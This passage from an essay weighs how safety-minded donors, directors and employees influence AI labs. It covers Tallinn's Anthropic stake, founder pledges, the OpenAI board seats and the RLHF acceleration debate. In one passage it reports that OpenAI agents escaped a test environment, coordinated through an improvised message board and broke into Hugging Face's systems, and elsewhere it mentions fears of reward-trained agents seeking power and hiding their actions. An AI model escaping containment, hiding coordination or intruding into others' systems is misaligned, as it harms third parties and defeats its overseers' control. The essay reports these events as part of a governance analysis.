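In 2025 Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* relays Forbes estimates that he put about $60 million into Anthropic and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion on paper at the offering price, about 260 times as much. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, people familiar with the investment told CNBC that he hadn't expected Anthropic to become profitable, so it would be wrong to credit him with foreseeing this gain when he invested.

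If *r* was 0.9, Tallinn added $6 million to Anthropic's budget and gained $15.6 billion in shares that an indifferent investor would otherwise own. He told Hsu that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on AI. At that rate, his stake could pay for the world's safety work for more than 15 years, if the price held and he could sell. This is probably the best argument for the early investments, and it holds even if his influence changed nothing.

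Tallinn adds that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs it more if AI progresses faster. Investing in AI is therefore a kind of insurance. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. AI shares would be worth $36 million if progress is fast and $4 million if it is slow, while a broad fund would be worth $20 million either way. Both are worth $20 million on average, but spending the AI shares on safety would do 40 percent more good, because they are worth more when each dollar does more good.

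However, a donor can get much of this insurance without funding a young lab, by buying shares in a listed chipmaker from another shareholder. That gives the company no new cash, and hardly anyone would take it as an endorsement. The case for buying into a lab early therefore has to rest on the higher return or on influence.

Tallinn's Anthropic fortune may also arrive too late for some of the work. He expects dangerous AI in years rather than decades, and he can't spend the money until 2027 because early shareholders must wait some months after the offering to sell. In 2025 he said a shortage of ready money was one limit on his giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said about half of his philanthropy didn't appear in its list.

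### What Anthropic's people have promised to give

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised far more than Tallinn's whole stake. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders were pledging 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that wealth at about $3.7 billion each at the time, which made the pledges worth roughly $21 billion. By November the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

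About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Early staff could pledge up to half of their equity, with the company matching it three to one, according to the forum comment *This is a good way to think about it*. The commenter thought, but was not sure, that these pledges are binding because the shares are already in donor-advised funds, whose money can go only to charity.

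In October Anthropic announced that it would also put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the later offering price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. With the earlier pledges, about a fifth of its stock would go to public benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). That would be worth $300 billion at the offering-price valuation of $1.5 trillion, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for all the commitments. It also points out that this is potential value and that the founders can revoke their pledges. The shares fell below the offering price within days of the listing.

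The fund is a company that Anthropic owns. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not said how it would govern the fund. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that the fund doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back.

Much of what people do give will go to causes other than AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that charities working on wild animals are among those preparing for the windfall, and others hope for money to fight extreme poverty. Anthropic has said it might use its fund to address job losses, and has ruled out lobbying and political donations. A donation that saves children from malaria does good that can be weighed against the harm a lab may do, but it doesn't make a catastrophe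 less likely.

Money that does go to safety can pay for researchers, model testing and policy work. To cancel 0.12 points of added risk, a donor with $10 billion would need each billion to remove 0.012 points, and nobody knows whether it would. Some safety work also takes time regardless of funding, because each result depends on the one before. If Anthropic's arrival made its rivals hurry, a grant in 2027 can't recover the lost months.

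### Who can take the money

The organizations best placed to use this money include some whose job is to evaluate Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that outside bodies review labs' safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

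A nonprofit has a stake in Anthropic's share price if its largest donors hold Anthropic stock, because a report that damages Anthropic also shrinks next year's donations. This matters even if the donors never threaten anyone, and they may sincerely prefer groups that share their outlook. Groups that want to stop frontier development, such as PauseAI, seem unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organization for that reason. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

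Recipients have very different rules about taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, all nonprofits that work on AI risk, had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

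Donors can remove their own conflict of interest more easily than they can remove their recipients'. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told The New York Times, according to KSL. But as long as the nonprofit holds the shares, the amount it can give away will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

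## How much influence over a lab is worth

If other investors would have supplied most of a lab's money anyway, influence is the main thing a safety-minded donor can add. The donor in the earlier example estimated a 20 percent chance that a board seat would change the lab's behaviour, and needed 24 percent to break even. To judge whether either figure is reasonable, the donor has to work out what must happen for the seat to have that effect.

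A director who wants to stop a dangerous decision must first hear about it in time. Objecting may then be enough to persuade the managers. If it isn't, the director must still be on the board when the dispute has to be settled, and the board must be willing to use its power, so the director usually needs a majority. Finally, the board's decision has to survive its opponents' attempts to reverse it.

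Suppose the managers don't listen. The director has a 70 percent chance of knowing about the problem, a 50 percent chance of still holding the seat, and a 60 percent chance of getting the board to act, and the board's decision has a 40 percent chance of standing. The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 8 percent. These numbers are invented. None looks hopeless on its own, which may be why people expect too much from a seat. At 8 percent, the donor's expected benefit falls from 0.10 points of risk to about 0.04, against 0.12 points of harm.

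Persuasion improves the odds a great deal. If the managers would listen to an informed director one time in four, the total chance of influence rises to 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12), or about 24 percent, where 0.12 is the combined chance of the last three steps. The bet then roughly breaks even, and nearly three-quarters of the seat's value comes from persuading managers without a vote.

Multiplying chances like this can also make influence look too small. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four chances raises the result from 8 percent to 17. Dividing a plan into enough steps can make it look hopeless. Each chance should also be estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, a director who has kept a seat through several disputes probably has allies, so the board is more likely to act.

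The influence discount is the amount by which a donor lowers an estimate of the benefit from access or power, because such estimates tend to be too high. A donor who lowers an estimate from 20 percent to 8 percent has applied a discount of 60 percent. Past cases give some idea of whether a discount that large is too harsh.

### What happened to the OpenAI seat

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of Open Philanthropy's grant. One defender of the grant recalls that Sam Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to take part more than selling it a board seat, and would have accepted a refusal. These friendly terms probably made it easier for Karnofsky to be heard. But people who later discussed the arrangement understood that it didn't bind future boards and that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after Karnofsky left.

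He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped start Anthropic. The personal ties that had brought Open Philanthropy close to OpenAI in 2017 therefore helped end its place on the board.

Helen Toner, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. Either way, the board's continued attention to catastrophic risk depended on who the directors were, and Open Philanthropy had no right to choose the next one.

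In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he was presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. But if she is right about ChatGPT, the safety-minded directors had no chance to discuss a major product launch before it happened.

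The seats also became less secure. At the start of 2023, people concerned about AI safety made up roughly half of the board. According to press headlines from that November, collected by the writer Gwern, directors disagreed for months over who should fill the vacancies, and Altman confronted a director over a research paper that discussed OpenAI. The director was Toner, and another report suggested that she might have come under pressure to leave.

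In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he had sent the pages as disappearing messages.

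Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". His phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Investors pushed for his return and considered suing the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and Toner left the board. By early 2024 none of the safety-minded directors remained.

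The directors could legally dismiss a chief executive, but they could not stop the staff, the investors or Microsoft, which supplied the computers, from withdrawing their support if they preferred him. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving. A donor who had read only OpenAI's legal documents in 2017 would have overestimated the chance that a dismissal would stand.

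But the case doesn't fully test whether a board seat held for safety can stop a dangerous project. The board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid, and it gave the public little explanation. Staff and investors would have had much less to accept if the board had ordered a delay to one model, and that order might have survived. One critic of the board's history thinks the grant was a reasonable purchase and the mistake was failing to defend the seat afterwards.

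### Good that nobody can make public

The defender who recalled Altman's invitation also argued that outsiders can't see most of what Karnofsky achieved. The defender wasn't sure how much anyone could legally share, but said that in general terms Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them.

This is plausible. A director who talks a chief executive out of a bad idea over lunch leaves no record of it, and in the example above, most of a seat's value comes from persuasion. The defender adds that it is hard to tell what any board member changed.

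However, an outsider can't give the claim much weight. A director would have the same duty of confidentiality whether they had achieved a lot or nothing, and their friends might defend them in the same words either way. Open Philanthropy could provide better evidence, without breaking confidentiality, if it let someone it didn't choose read the annual reviews it had planned and publish a general conclusion.

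### DeepMind's attempts to stay independent

DeepMind's founders tried to secure outside oversight of their company. Google promised an ethics board as a condition of the 2014 sale, but according to Tallinn, the board failed.

The founders then spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing to it.

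The founders were much better placed than an outside director. They knew what DeepMind was building, Google had good reason to keep them happy, and they had years to make their case. But their bargaining position was strongest before the sale. Afterwards Google owned the research and paid for the staff and computers, so the founders could threaten to resign but couldn't take DeepMind with them.

Altman could make a stronger threat in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to employ almost everyone who followed him. In both cases, whoever could pay for the lab's people and computers prevailed over those who wanted an independent check. A small investor or a lone safety director is unlikely to have that much money.

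The promise of an ethics board may have made Google more careful in ways that never became public. But donors who expected an independent body with power over DeepMind's most dangerous work didn't get one.

### Why the most promising seat tends to disappoint

There is also a statistical reason for the influence discount, which applies even to donors with no bias towards optimism. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler show that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than they estimated.

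Suppose a funder is comparing three grants that, unknown to the funder, are all worth zero. The funder's estimate for each has a random error whose standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 1. The errors average zero, so the funder is neither an optimist nor a pessimist. But the highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, because a grant is more likely to come top if the funder has overestimated it. A funder who picks the top grant will therefore usually expect to do some good, but will do none. With ten grants, the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

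The remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected from a bet of this kind before studying the particular case. If both the errors and the true values follow a bell curve, the correct mixture is:

*adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior*

*w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The weight *w* is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise.

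For example, a funder estimates that a board seat would lower catastrophic risk by 0.03 points. The funder also thinks that bets of this kind have been slightly harmful on average, at −0.02 points, and that their true values vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate rests on guesses about people and politics, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *w* is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × (−0.02), or −0.01. The funder should therefore turn down the seat, even though the original estimate was positive.

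Adjusting for the prior changes precise estimates much less. Suppose a small research grant has an estimated value of +0.01, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.01. With the same pessimistic prior, the adjusted estimate is about +0.009. The grant is therefore a better choice than the board seat, even though the board seat's initial estimate was three times as high.

The estimate changes sign only because the prior is negative. With a prior of zero, the seat's value would shrink to +0.006 and could never fall below zero. A funder who thinks the early labs made the world safer would use a positive prior and might accept the seat. A funder who is less sure of the prior should give it less weight. For example, if true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the adjusted estimate is +0.005. The formula can't settle the argument about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it shows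 how a funder's position in that argument should affect a decision about a new seat.

A funder should also avoid applying the same discount twice. If the funder used past cases to estimate the chances of being informed or keeping the seat, those estimates already include part of the discount.

The same kind of selection affects who takes these jobs. If a lab approaches ten safety researchers about a role, the ones who say yes will tend to be those with the highest hopes for it. The lab also decides whom to ask, and may prefer a critic who is easy to work with.

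### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the technical advisers whose views informed the 2017 grant. He later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but under the Foundation's terms he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

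In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers currently train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, and he fears this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, stressing that these figures are subjective and don't come from a precise model. They imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so on his view having influence now matters a good deal.

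He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it did what the situation requires. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

With estimates like these, even weak influence could be worth a lot. If the seat had an 8 percent chance of lowering a 15 percent risk by a tenth, the expected benefit would be about 0.12 percentage points, three times what the donor in the opening example got from the same chance. The seat also comes without a grant, so it gives OpenAI no extra money to speed up AI. The main drawbacks are the approval his name lends the company and whatever he can no longer do or say elsewhere.

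One of those drawbacks is already clear. Christiano remains an adviser to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, so the government loses an experienced evaluator for as long as he keeps the seat. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) also reports criticism that AI companies recruit senior officials to influence regulation.

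### What the committee can do

The committee's powers are much clearer than Karnofsky's were. They appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In effect, it also has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

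The attorney general must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can resolve disputes over the agreement. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, described the committee's intended role as "pretty active", according to KPBS (2025).

| | Karnofsky, 2017 | Christiano, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Seat accompanied a $30 million grant | No grant |
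| Board | Nonprofit that ran OpenAI directly | Nonprofit that controls a separate company; no vote on the company's board |
| Safety role | Oversight together with one other director | Place on a committee that can halt releases |
| Outside backing | None in the published terms | Agreements with two state attorneys general |
| Main tie to OpenAI | Lived with two of its researchers | Former employee; says he holds no shares |

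There is some evidence that OpenAI's managers listen to the committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and OpenAI hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the delays happened. A company may also accept a short delay much more readily than an order to abandon a model it has spent billions on.

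The bigger doubt is whether the committee hears about problems early enough. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board but hadn't grasped its significance. In late June staff connected suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and it isn't clear whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

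Halting a release may also come too late. One sceptic argued that most extinction risk comes from training powerful models and using them internally, before any release. The committee's right of approval might cover those activities, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates this right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter.

Christiano also needs allies on the committee. It had four members at the time of the restructuring, so he has one vote in five if they all stayed. Kolter had been the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. Altman and nearly all of the other directors sit on both boards, which might make it hard for them to halt a product the company is counting on.

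The agreements address part of this problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports a condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI still had only one such director when Not For Private Gain wrote its September update. Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to fill the gap. A legal condition may have helped create the kind of position that Open Philanthropy once obtained with a large grant. But the condition doesn't require OpenAI to choose someone who worries about catastrophe, so a later board could replace him with someone who doesn't.

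The attorneys general give the committee support that the board lacked in 2023. They could object if OpenAI tried to remove the committee's powers. But they can't make researchers stay at a company whose committee has halted their work, or make investors keep funding it. A major halt would probably be more likely to stand now than in 2023, but nobody has tried one.

### The argument over Christiano's decision

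Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, publicly opposed the appointment. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the work called AI safety, and that the safety community can't reliably improve the world until it gets better at dealing with opponents. He thought this begins with speaking honestly about the companies, and he saw Christiano's new role as a commitment not to do so. He said affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with too little integrity. He also resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, because Christiano's views influence its strategy so strongly.

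One reply was that the safety community can divide the work, with some people joining powerful institutions and giving up part of their public voice while others stay independent and say what they think. Christiano had written much less in public since he joined the government, so he may have had less of a public voice left to lose. Another participant asked why anyone should accept having to choose between joining a powerful institution and speaking freely.

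Both sides can cite Christiano's statement. In it he accuses the whole industry, including OpenAI, of failing to make the risk acceptable, which is blunt for a new director. But some readers thought he had softened his tone because of the role. Nobody knows what he would have written as an outsider, and readers will have the same difficulty judging anything he says about OpenAI while he is on the board.

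One commenter thinks it unethical to take any technical job at OpenAI, but he found the board role defensible because he trusted Christiano to leave if necessary and explain why. Others then asked about an agreement Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021.

At that time OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, gave up shares that made up 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than sign.

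In 2024, after its non-disparagement agreements became public, OpenAI wrote to former employees about them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. Its list of possible signatories included Christiano, who by then was head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The concern was that people whose jobs involved evaluating OpenAI might be bound by a secret promise not to criticise it.

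After his appointment, Christiano confirmed he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and acknowledged he had never addressed it publicly. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none, and he disagreed with his questioner's account of what the agreement meant in law and in practice. The commenter who had defended the board role found his reply reasonable.

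The lack of shares removes the most obvious financial threat. But he stayed silent about the agreement for about five years, including while he held a government job, when the public had a strong interest in knowing. That is a reason to be less confident that he would speak up quickly about a problem on the board. He could partly address this concern by publishing the terms of any confidentiality duty he now has and saying what he would do if OpenAI overruled or ignored the committee.

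### Staying inside or resigning in public

Employees have no vote on a lab's board, but they often see a problem before any director does. They also have great power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped restore a chief executive whom the safety-minded directors had removed.

A single employee or small team has much less influence. Managers can listen to their concerns and then move them to other work. In 2024, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. It later disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader became "chief futurist". The former members may still have influence in their new jobs, but they no longer have a team dedicated to promoting that aim.

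By contrast, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X the day before Christiano's appointment that he was resigning because both companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

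The resignation also prompted people who stayed to share information. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A current employee who says this may be more persuasive than a former one, but Hubinger might not have said it that week if Coxon hadn't resigned.

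Not every resignation will get this much attention. The Wall Street Journal covered Coxon's departure, and one observer pointed out that he probably had to find an interested journalist and time his announcement to match the article. He also resigned a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. The tenth researcher to resign will probably get less attention than Coxon did. And although Coxon reached 100 million people, that doesn't mean he changed what a lab does.

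Some people recommend a third course, which is to stay but refuse any work that seems harmful and let the company decide whether to fire you. A company that fires a respected researcher for a moral objection risks losing the trust of its other staff. Risking a very large salary is also good evidence to colleagues that the researcher is sincere. One former OpenAI employee said that from his first day he had refused to work on improving capabilities, though he had an easygoing manager and was already well known in the field.

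Opponents expect that most companies would sideline an employee who refused work on principle, then wait for a more convenient reason to dismiss them. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell the refusal from poor work, whereas a resignation is easier to understand. Many tasks also don't look clearly harmful to the person doing them. A safety researcher might spend years making models more reliable and only later conclude that the work mainly helped the company release them sooner.

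How much an employee gives up by leaving depends heavily on the job. Someone who can stop a dangerous test, or whose manager regularly changes plans after hearing their objections, would lose that influence by resigning. Someone who only hopes to have influence after another promotion is relying on several more steps going right, and will probably find it harder to leave as their salary grows and more of their friends work at the company. Former employees can also start outside organizations or advise governments, and some can return, as Christiano did to OpenAI.

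## How safety work speeds up AI, and how to keep count of it

A safety researcher who joins a lab hoping to influence it also brings skills that the lab can use to build more capable AI. Grants, papers and new companies can speed up AI too, whatever their purpose. This side effect is an acceleration externality, because the harm from faster AI progress falls on everyone, not just on the people who chose the project.

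Guesses about how much safety work has sped up AI vary widely. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano makes a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* puts the effect of the whole safety community at 24 to 48 months at most. Christiano's guess covers only his own work, but nobody has worked out which other people and projects would account for the difference.

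### Five channels

Money is usually the easiest contribution to replace, at least at a lab with plenty of willing investors. But some money speeds up AI more than other money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guesses in his reply to Christiano that a dollar of investment attracted by ChatGPT speeds up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested in AI, because more of that money goes to companies trying to build AGI.

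Skilled people turn the money into working systems, and they are hardest to replace when few others believe in their work. Ngo recalls that in 2019 almost nobody at DeepMind except Shane Legg had much sympathy for the idea that AGI might be only about six years away. Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI and in 2020 started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Labs can replace people more easily today. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI whose work is hard to check, says that labs can often move other researchers onto safety work that also improves their products.

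A published idea can speed up every lab at once because it is easy to copy. Someone else will usually find the idea eventually, so the speedup depends on how long that would take. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common. Publicising it immediately might have made the technique common a year earlier, but sped up AI as a whole by much less.

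Competition makes labs work faster. Irving couldn't tell his new colleagues at DeepMind what OpenAI had built, but he could tell them to up their game, according to a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. How much of this speedup would have happened anyway depends on whether another competitor would have alarmed DeepMind, and how soon.

Public excitement attracts investors, students and founders. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, according to a Reuters report that Habryka quotes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Excitement also makes voters and politicians pay attention to AI, so its effects are not all bad. Christiano thinks the public would have noticed how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT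 brought most of the excitement forward by only a few months.

These channels affect each other. Excitement brings in money, which is then used to hire people. To avoid counting the same effect twice, it makes sense to record it only under the channel the project affected first.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. Such a model may respond to a question by writing more questions, because lists of questions often continue that way. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces several answers to each of many requests, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these rankings:

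*chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training then uses these scores on many more requests to shift the language model towards high-scoring answers, so people don't have to rate every answer.

Christiano regarded RLHF as a basic solution that researchers should build before attempting harder ones. He expected it to have problems once people could no longer judge an AI system's work, and he hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later.

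His first project at OpenAI succeeded in 2017. Irving then led a team that applied the method to language models, and Christiano took over when Irving left. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members went on to put it into practice.

Meanwhile Dario Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build larger language models. This work culminated in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 specialised chips. One reason Amodei gave for building larger models was that people could only have a meaningful conversation about human values with a stronger model. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this plan and Christiano opposed it.

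In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback. The raters OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. For the requests that OpenAI's customers typically sent, human feedback improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did.

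Around the same time, John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, was working on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model with access to sources would be more honest. This persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join. Another OpenAI researcher recalls arguing at the time that this was obviously a bad theory of how to help.

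ChatGPT followed in November 2022. One person who was around the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, but dropped the unreliable browsing.

By then, safety-minded researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic had also used human feedback to build conversational models. Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by saying that someone else would do it. But the people most likely to do it also worried about AI risk and were using the same excuse. Like the ten investors in one lab, each group could correctly call itself replaceable, but together they made the product arrive sooner.

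### How much human feedback mattered

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He thinks it took off because it was easy to use, was built for conversation, and reached people who hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He says the difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other with full RLHF, was real but modest. He also thinks Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. If safety researchers did serious harm, Christiano thinks it was by helping to train large language models in the first place.

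Habryka replied that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed, because the underlying model had also improved a lot. Habryka added that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system, and its staff largely came from OpenAI. He also doubted that Schulman was an independent replacement, because Schulman cared about safety too and might not have done the work if Christiano had argued that it would help to commercialise AI.

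In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, so Habryka treated it as a test of the dispute, and he judged it commercially unviable. Another participant objected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which earlier models without RLHF did not do.

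Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the finding that the small InstructGPT model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had received supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison was with the original GPT-3, and OpenAI's paper treats the fine-tuned version as a separate model. The result therefore shows that InstructGPT's training as a whole worked very well, but not how much of the gain OpenAI could have got from good examples alone, which is what Christiano and Habryka disagree about.

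Beth Barnes, a researcher who has also worked at OpenAI, raised another problem with Ngo's evidence. OpenAI trained the model to please its labelers, so the model may have learned their particular tastes. The paper partly answers this, because people who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT. Ngo later accepted that correcting for such overfitting could considerably reduce the hundredfold figure. Habryka's side gets some support from Demis Hassabis, who had doubted the method at DeepMind but said of DeepMind's own attempt that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

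Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once they used numbers. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He thought that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was more dangerous than average and gave more weight to the race between Microsoft and Google. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his estimate it sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks.

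Nobody in this exchange claimed that human feedback sped up AI by years. Ngo takes no firm view on whether the acceleration was bad for the world. He objects mainly to the quality of the reasoning, and thinks Christiano's account is defensive where it should be neutral. One commenter replied that the size of the harm still matters. The people Ngo criticises believe that speeding up AI can be worthwhile if the benefits are large enough, so he has to show that the benefits were too small.

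Marks thinks there were real benefits. He says today's models could do much more damage but mostly refrain, and that they write out their reasoning in language people can monitor. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

### Whether early acceleration makes later progress safer

Christiano also argues that delay would have done less good than it seems, because it creates an overhang. AI progress depends on chips, money, good methods and an understanding of what AI can do. If researchers hold back on methods, chips keep accumulating. Whoever later finds the methods can use all those chips at once, and AI may go from fairly harmless to very dangerous in a short time. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he wants that stage to last as long as possible,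 even if it starts sooner.

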